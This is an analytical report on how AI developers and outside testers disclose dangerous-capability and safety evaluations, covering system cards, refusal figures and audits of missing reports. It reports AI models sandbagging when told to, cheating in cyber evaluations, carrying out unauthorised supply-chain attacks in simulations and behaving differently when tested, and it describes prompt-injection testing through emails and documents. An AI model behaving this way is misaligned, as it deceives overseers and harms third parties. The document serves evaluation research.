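Outside testers now publish some of the information STREAM requires. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test and a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The report also says that the score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and that the main variant tested had its biological classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

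SecureBio's results also show why readers need to know which version of a model produced a score. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, an early variant without classifiers refused 2.1% of requests. An updated variant without classifiers refused all of them, as did every variant with full production safeguards. A variant with no biological safeguards refused none.

The SecureBio report includes dates that help show how long OpenAI had to interpret the results. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. Under a strict reading of STREAM, OpenAI would get no credit for any of this information unless it repeated it in its own card. The rule makes sense for a reader with only one document, but the resulting score would understate how much the public can now learn about GPT-6.2 Astra.

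As models outperform experts on benchmarks by wider margins, developers are less likely to be able to rule out danger with low scores, and they rely more on expert judgement. The LessWrong review found that Anthropic relied mostly on expert red teaming to argue that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. It published their overall verdict, that the model showed weakness at this, but withheld the specific findings as too dangerous to release.

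STREAM's criteria for human graders are meant for benchmarks but fit this kind of evidence fairly well. They cover the graders' number, qualifications and recruitment, and how often they disagreed. An agreement statistic for only two or three experts would mean little, so a developer would do better to describe any disagreement in words. Independent confirmation would also help. Anthropic gave outside testers access to a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks but, according to the review, disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

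### Cyberattacks and loss of control

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement would be "relatively straightforward". This seems right for cyberattacks, since readers still need to know how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, which version they tested and how many attempts it had. A human baseline may matter less, because a working attack on a widely used browser is alarming even if nobody knows how many experts could have written it.

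In its summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests, including ExploitBench and one based on Firefox, so outsiders can look some of them up. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests it reports. But the summary compares the models only with earlier Claude models, just as Google's 2025 chart made comparisons only with earlier Gemini models.

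EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, and "High" for AI self-improvement. Once a developer accepts that a model has reached a level, readers have less need to know what result would have ruled that level out and more need for detail about the safeguards. STREAM covers safeguards only as conditions of the test.

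Tests for loss of control would require larger changes to the standard. Many of them measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. STREAM has no criterion for this problem, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it. The section is part of roughly 50 pages on the model's alignment and how well humans can monitor it, which also include evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

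Readers of these pages also need to know which version of a test produced a result. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. It put GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The dated change log records this revision.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives general guidance for tests of any hazard. It advises evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. Its main recommendations are much more general than STREAM's criteria, so two developers could follow them and still disclose very different amounts about elicitation.

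Evidence from outside the planned tests can change a developer's conclusion. In its latest judgement on alignment risk, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. A list of falsification conditions written in advance might well have left out such incidents, which is a good reason to let developers revise the list if they explain why.

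## Whether the reported results support the safety conclusions

A developer can report a test in full and still draw a conclusion the results do not support. In model reports, developers usually argue for release in four steps: the model got a certain score on a test, that score is below the threshold for concern, the model therefore lacks the dangerous capability, and so releasing it is acceptable.

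Each step from a test score to a safety conclusion needs its own support. The score is weak evidence if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. The threshold needs a basis, such as the performance of human experts. A model that scores below a sensible threshold may still have the capability if the test measures something only loosely related to it, and a model that lacks one dangerous capability may have another.

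### The argument in the 2025 reports

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic interpreted their own tests. He looked at largely the same reports that Reed and colleagues scored against STREAM. Stein-Perlman concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims, chiefly because the companies did not explain how they drew those claims from the results.

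The clearest example is biology in OpenAI's report on o3. On one of four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming saturated. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. A model that beats experts at written questions may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but OpenAI did not give this reason or any other for its conclusion. It also did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

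Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red teaming, which might have supported this conclusion, but published only the scores on six multiple-choice tests. Those scores can't show whether a model helps someone get through a stage of a project.

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also thought two of Anthropic's thresholds were absurd. For an earlier model, Anthropic had called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it used the test again and reported that the models were below the threshold,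 without mentioning its earlier judgement.

The cybersecurity results were no easier to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises without using the internet. OpenAI ruled out a dangerous level of skill on the grounds that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at these exercises, but it did not say what percentage would be sufficient. For one of its two key indicators, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three tests. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, although it did not publish a threshold either.

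### How much effort went into the score

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' scores were too low because of weak elicitation. For example, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from its predecessor. METR had already got 0.51 from that predecessor on the same tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the predecessor was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

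The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Both figures are correct, but which is more relevant depends on how easily the user can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone who asks a model to speed up a program can run ten versions and keep the fastest, so the higher score better reflects how useful the model is for that job. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that an attempt has failed, so the single-attempt score is more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks, although several would have been more realistic.

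Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking these examples because they were bad, since the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how often developers underestimate their models. The broader claim that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than real ones therefore goes beyond the evidence.

One reader supported that claim by reporting that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities with the right set-up. Another defended very high thresholds, arguing that a model can beat experts on a test and still be much less useful than an expert, because tests are short and self-contained while real projects require keeping track of a great deal over a long time. This was a reasonable defence in 2025, but it is weaker now that models can work on a single problem for more than a day,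 as OpenAI's newer cyber tests show. A third reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation, a fair question for any critic of the companies' tests.

Stein-Perlman also doubted whether the tests matter much, because companies seemed unlikely to change their safeguards or release decisions in response to the results. In 2026, however, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, which is some evidence to the contrary.

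### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

A developer can also argue that a model is safe to release even if it has a dangerous capability, because safeguards will prevent anyone from using that capability. Within a few months of Stein-Perlman's analysis, this had become the main argument about biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology.

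After the change, weak elicitation can no longer lead a developer to underestimate the danger, because the developer already assumes its model is dangerous. But the developer now has to show that its safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, and that its security stops outsiders from stealing the model and running it without those safeguards.

In a second analysis, Stein-Perlman found the evidence uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had described their classifiers and published decent evidence that they worked, though not a complete argument. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its classifiers, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. The claims about preventing theft had less support. OpenAI did not say which kinds of attacker it could keep out. Anthropic did, but its standard did not cover some insiders, and an outsider could hack an insider's account.

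A safeguards argument needs both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in early 2025, points out that a model can give harmless answers either because it knows little or because its safeguards are strong. In the first case, a more knowledgeable successor may be dangerous, while in the second, the model itself becomes dangerous as soon as a safeguard fails or someone steals it.

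*Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports a small experiment that tested both what models knew about hazardous chemistry and whether they would help with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 45% correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for dangerous help, GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and o1 and Gemini with fewer than 15%. o1 would therefore have been grouped with GPT-4o on the knowledge test alone, but with Gemini on the compliance test alone. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the public models to answer.

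Of the companies examined, only OpenAI had published both kinds of result at that time, and only for o1. Anthropic reported tests of versions that rarely refused, and Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta reported in a single sentence that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

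OpenAI published its reasoning about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra in stages. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level in its safety framework. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at that level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later.

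OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra a goal and then supervised only to ensure safety and check the results. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked for an attack on the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

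Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, is weaker evidence. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high because Astra could have learned about the vulnerabilities in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability in the task and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's commentary on the release, reports a 39% score on that version. The fall from 100% may exaggerate the effect of memory, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success.

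An outside company, Irregular, also found a large increase in skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On Irregular's evidence alone, Astra might not have met the definition of Critical. OpenAI's own tests differed from Irregular's in several ways, and its experts let Astra use the web and run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's evidence covers only two fully hardened targets, while the definition requires "many". OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading of uncertain evidence, the reverse of what Stein-Perlman found in the o3 report.

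### GPT-6 Astra's biology tests

In the biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI addresses several of the 2025 complaints. It gives a threshold for each test and explains where the threshold came from. For the High level, which concerns help for novices, the thresholds reflect the performance of human experts.

| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
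|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and treated Astra as High. The tacit knowledge test exceeded the threshold only because Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This scoring gives an upper limit on Astra's knowledge, which is the right figure for a cautious decision but a poor estimate of what the model knows. SecureBio, which leaves refusals out of the calculation, got 57.8% on its virology test. Applying the same method to OpenAI's virology figures gives about 60%, so the two results agree fairly well.

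OpenAI still argued that Astra lacks Critical-level capability in biology. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests, which involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments. For three of the tests, OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, and it fell short too. Most scores were well below the thresholds, but OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and based most of them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

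OpenAI disclosed another problem that affects all conclusions of this kind. When it instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance if Astra tried to hide it. This does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

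### OpenAI's evidence for its safeguards

Because Astra is rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, the case for releasing it depends on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile prompts designed to obtain help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This test measured only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI adds. Four outside companies tested the full system and found no bypasses that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found such bypasses in its own searches and reports that it has dealt with them.

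These figures are good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor. They don't show whether it is hard enough, because Astra can also do much more damage when a safeguard fails. OpenAI's leadership used an internal report to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the card contains a summary of that report. Withholding some of the details is sensible, since they could help attackers, but readers cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind the decision.

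SecureBio's results suggest that OpenAI's own refusal figures look better than an outsider's would. To its credit, OpenAI published both in the same document. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts and 97.0% of the dual-use ones. SecureBio found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations used different prompts and may disagree about what a model should refuse, so the lower figure does not refute the higher ones.

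### Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic began releasing the same model under two names in June 2026, with Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, for everyone else. This makes the distinction between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results unusually clear.

For cyberattacks, however, Anthropic published capability results only for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. It reasoned that Fable 5.1 must be about as capable as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's classifiers consistently intervened in all its cyber capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. This is plausible for ordinary requests, but for determined attackers it depends on how well the classifiers resist evasion. Anthropic tested this separately and found no evidence of a critical failure.

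Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 (help with known biological or chemical weapons), so it assumed that the model had and relied on safeguards. For CB-2 (help with novel ones), it argued that the model lacked the capability.

The automated tests do little to support the CB-2 conclusion. Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of the human participants at designing RNA sequences, and it beat a specialised protein model at predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. Both results passed Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability. Anthropic had described success on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so the scores cannot rule CB-2 out.

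The virus-shell test also shows how much the conclusion depends on the threshold. OpenAI used a related test from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics, but set its threshold at 0.600, about twice the specialised protein model's score of 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, which is below that threshold but far above the protein model's score. Astra would probably have passed by Anthropic's standard. The two tests provide different data and are scored differently, so the models' results are not directly comparable.

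The conclusion that the model does not reach CB-2 therefore rests mainly on the expert red teaming. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, the biologists' median rating was 2. Nobody gave a 4. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic lists the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, including a lack of original ideas and overly optimistic plans. Readers who disagree with the judgement can still see what it was based on, which they could not with o3.

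Some of the evidence in the card counts against its safety conclusion. In one exercise, five teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish the work of teams with plant disease specialists from that of teams without them. This matters because CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, although the task was defensive and the teams with specialists still did slightly better. The experts used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in that version than in the final model. It acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

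Anthropic no longer runs many of its older tests of whether models can automate AI research, because recent models have passed the best human scores. Its main evidence is that its staff have used Mythos 5.1 extensively and do not think it could replace them. It also says that a model able to replace them should score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, and treats Mythos 5.1's score as further evidence that it cannot. The 85% threshold is close to the kind of falsification condition that Reed and colleagues asked for, but outsiders cannot run the test.

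METR's assessment broadly supported Anthropic's conclusion. It found Mythos 5.1 below expert level at tasks requiring research judgement and probably unable to automate projects lasting several weeks. But METR had ten working days of access, drew mainly on information from Anthropic, and said it was not checking whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds. It also found that the model's gains on one training task were consistent with faster-than-usual progress in some skills. Anthropic's summary accurately describes METR's findings as "consistent with" its own assessment but leaves out these qualifications.

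### CAISI's retest of GLM-5.2

Outside tests are more independent when the developer does not control access, as with open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its findings with the developer's claims.

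| Subject | Z.ai's report | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | Scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 | Reproduced both |
| Coding, compared with open models | The strongest | Probably correct |
| Coding, compared with Claude | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test |
| Cyberattack skills | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | No results | Probably better than other open models |
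| Refusal of dangerous requests | No results | Mixed |

CAISI's results supported Z.ai's published scores where it tried to reproduce them, and the main disagreement was over a favourable comparison with a competitor. CAISI measured coding with a private test, so Z.ai could not have trained on it, but nobody outside CAISI can check the result. CAISI is also a US agency assessing a Chinese competitor, so it is not neutral, although several of its findings were favourable to Z.ai.

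The missing results matter more for hazards than the disputed one. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, though fewer than other Chinese models. Z.ai gave users no figures on any of this. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, CAISI's results show only the minimum risk of misuse.

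Elicitation also affected CAISI's results. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outside tester who did not know about the prompt could have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating its scores.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The sharpest conflict between a 2026 report and an outside test concerns Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious problems with Astra as with Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

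On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the opposite pattern in its simulations, where Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a situation its developer did not test. OpenAI had added a warning to the card on September 9 that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings. AISI's result suggests that the warning was justified and that "better aligned" was too general a description of the evidence.

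AISI's cyber tests have mostly shown capabilities as strong as the developers reported, or stronger than anyone had forecast. They also allow comparisons between different companies' models, which system cards rarely make. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models about equally capable. Both completed a simulated attack on a company's network, but the network GPT-5.5 attacked had no active defences, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-defended one.

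Outside testers now face the same problems as developers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models have outperformed AISI's earlier trend and begun to exceed the limits of its tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined had tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, using shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of solving the task as intended. If testers miss this, the score overstates the model's skill at the task, and the rule-breaking, which is more worrying, goes unreported.

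## Models released with no safety report or a late one

Studies that assess the content of safety reports leave out models released without one. Reed and colleagues chose three model reports partly because they were detailed, and Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers had published. In studies like these, a developer that publishes nothing doesn't lower the average, although a poor report would.

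An audit of releases removes this advantage. The auditor lists every model a company released in some period, looks for safety results on each one, and compares the date the results were published with the date the model was released. The dates matter because someone who collects reports a year later cannot easily tell a report published on time from one published three months after the model's release.

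### Nine Chinese developers

The largest audit of this kind covers China. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a review of 857 releases from 2021 to September 15, 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a summary of Reuters' story, China Economic Review (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

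Another 16 releases got their results after launch, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press. The other two figures in the table come from subtraction.

| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety results after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Safety results, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
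| Probably some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing on safety | 813 | 94.9% |

Even if all six releases with unclear timing had their results on time, the share with results by launch would be only 1.8%.

For the 16 late releases, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. These figures cover only developers that eventually published something. Most models from Chinese developers have never had a safety result published, so 42 days is not the typical wait for one.

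SemiAnalysis accepted any specific result for a particular model version on harmful answers, evasion of safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This standard is fairly lenient, since a single refusal rate would presumably meet it. Four of the nine documents available by launch described how safely the model behaved. Only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities, and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to assessing them properly.

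### Whether 857 is the right denominator

The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so many must be minor variants. A developer might release a model in six sizes and publish safety results only for the largest. A strict match would count the other five as undocumented, although a reader might reasonably consider the whole family covered.

This could make 3.6% much too low an estimate of the share of distinct models with safety results. If every release belonged to a family of six and each of the 31 results covered a different family, the 857 releases would make up about 143 families. Of these, 22% would have a safety result and 6% would have had one by launch. Even under these assumptions, which are about as generous as is reasonable, most families would have no safety result.

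The inclusion of old models is a weaker objection. It would be unfair to expect a dangerous-capability chapter for a model released in 2021, two years before OpenAI's GPT-4 card, but Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models also had no published results. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers have released them only since late 2024, when system cards were already common in the US.

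The Future of Life Institute's grades avoid both problems because they cover one current flagship model per company. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all failed the risk assessment domain, mostly because the institute's staff found little evidence. So the gap in Chinese documentation extends to flagship models.

### Tests that nobody outside can see

Both accounts of the audit acknowledge that a developer may have tested its model without publishing anything. China requires AI systems offered to the public to pass content security checks before release, according to a news item reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Many of the 813 releases have therefore probably undergone some test whose results went to a regulator.

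Those results would probably not fill the most serious gap, which is the lack of testing for dangerous capabilities. According to Antipov, Chinese regulation mainly covers applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and does not require developers of leading models to test for dangerous capabilities. A model could therefore pass every content check without anyone testing whether it can help with a cyberattack. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published a safety framework that discusses models deceiving their evaluators and escaping from isolated environments, but it sets no binding thresholds.

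Chinese institutions also publish test results without identifying the models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and analyses Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But it anonymised most of the results, so someone choosing between Qwen models could not use them to avoid a risky one.

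The newsletter's author, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, had missed these tests in an earlier post and wrongly concluded that CAICT's safety work had narrowed. SemiAnalysis may have overlooked some published evaluations too, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall finding.

### No comparable figure for the US

Nobody seems to have applied the same method to US developers, so there is no US figure to compare with the 3.6%. The closest substitute comes from the Transparency Index, in which four of 13 companies (31%) published risk test results when they released their flagship model. However, that figure covers one model per company, and the 13 include Chinese and European developers.

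US developers also release many variants. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, without a system card for any of them, so an audit using SemiAnalysis's rules would count three releases without results at launch. The share of releases with results at launch would almost certainly be higher for American models than for Chinese ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so much about their main models. But it could be well below what those companies' flagship reports suggest.

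### Child safety in image and video generators

A smaller audit includes American and Chinese developers but covers a single hazard. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for a model card or system card for each of 14 widely used image and video generators from public leaderboards, then checked whether the card covered children, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a child protection non-profit.

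| Generators | Card | Children | Explicit content | Abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, Sora 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DALL-E 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No | – | – | – |

Of the 14 models examined, only OpenAI's two Sora models (14%) had sections dedicated to child safety. A study limited to models with published cards would have found two out of nine (22%) and left out Midjourney and Grok Imagine, two of the best-known generators.

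Kale and colleagues warn that a missing disclosure does not show that safeguards are missing. They looked only at each model's own card, so they would not have counted measures that a company describes in a general policy. They also define their criterion as an evaluation in one place and as any disclosure in another, so it is unclear how they would have marked a card that only states a rule against such images.

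US law partly explains the lack of disclosure about child sexual abuse material. Deliberately generating it is illegal, even as a test, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject. They cannot lawfully report in a model card how often a model produces such images when asked. They can still disclose what they removed from the training data, which stand-ins they tested and what their filters block.

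Readers would need fairly specific information about the training data, because a model can combine features that appear only separately in that data. Kale and colleagues showed this with innocuous features, training a model on 4,000 pictures of people with black hair and no glasses and 250 pictures of other people wearing glasses. They could then steer it into producing black-haired people with glasses 27% of the time, although no training picture showed the two together. A generator might similarly combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. Readers of a card that reports only the removal of known abuse images would therefore not know whether the model can produce new ones.

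Kale and colleagues also report that most AI-generated abuse material already comes from open models, so many offenders have evidently found these models without help from a model card. This weakens the reasonable argument that detailed disclosure could help offenders find the least protected models. SDXL, FLUX.1, Janus and Z-Image all have downloadable weights, and none of their cards covers abuse material.

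### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

The best-known missing and late reports from leading American developers date from 2025.

| Model | Released | First report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on all significant new models more powerful than any already available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, made a voluntary commitment to assess severe risks and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. Neither commitment included a deadline for publishing a report.

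Google said that its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental", that it had already done safety testing, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. However, within a week of the launch Google was offering the model to free Gemini users, so the "experimental" label had little to do with how many people could use or misuse it. The first model card was short, and Google published a fuller version on April 28. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

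The report came late by any ordinary standard, as the parliamentarians said. It is harder to show that Google broke a promise, because the Seoul text sets no deadline and lets companies withhold sensitive information.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's head of safety systems later added that it was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. This fits the White House commitment, which exempts models that do not advance the frontier, and it is a reasonable way to save effort. It works less well for hazards that do not depend on raw capability. A model less intelligent than o3 could still be easier to talk into giving dangerous help, and o3's card would not reveal that. A month after the release, OpenAI opened a website with safety scores for its models, which partly made up for the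 missing card.

Grok 4 is the hardest of the three cases to defend. xAI presented it as the most intelligent model in the world, so the company could not plausibly claim that it was too minor to need a safety report, and paying customers had access from the start. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had the results while customers were using the model but took six weeks to publish them. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, although OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report three months earlier.

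In the first two cases, Google relied on the label "experimental" and OpenAI on "frontier", terms that each company could define for itself. An auditor has to decide whether to accept such labels. SemiAnalysis counted every release, which prevents developers from excluding a model by how they label it but also brings many minor models into the sample.

### Late and missing results in 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, but published the results of its updated alignment tests 19 days later. Comparing the card's publication date with the model's release date would miss this delay. It is visible only because OpenAI keeps a dated change log. A developer that replaced its card without noting the change would appear to have published everything on time.

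Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2 has the clearest gap that year among the companies discussed here. CAISI noted that the report gave no results for resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions. CAISI tested this itself by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than the closed US models in the comparison.

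People who connected GLM-5.2 to their email had no official figure for the risk of doing so until CAISI published one. Z.ai seems to have improved quickly, since GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper capability assessment among the models in the SemiAnalysis audit, which ended in mid-September.

### Counting pages

Published reports are easiest to compare by length. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had six pages. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, published the same day, had just over 30, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published a month later, had 120. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 210.

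A very low page count is informative, because a six-page document cannot hold a full account of tests for biological, cyber and other severe risks. Above that level, length is a poor guide to quality. Anthropic's Claude 4 card was more than three times as long as OpenAI's o3 card, yet Reed and colleagues found that its best-described biology test at least partly met only 11 of their criteria, the same number as one of o3's biology tests. The extra pages covered other subjects, including the models' behaviour and possible welfare.

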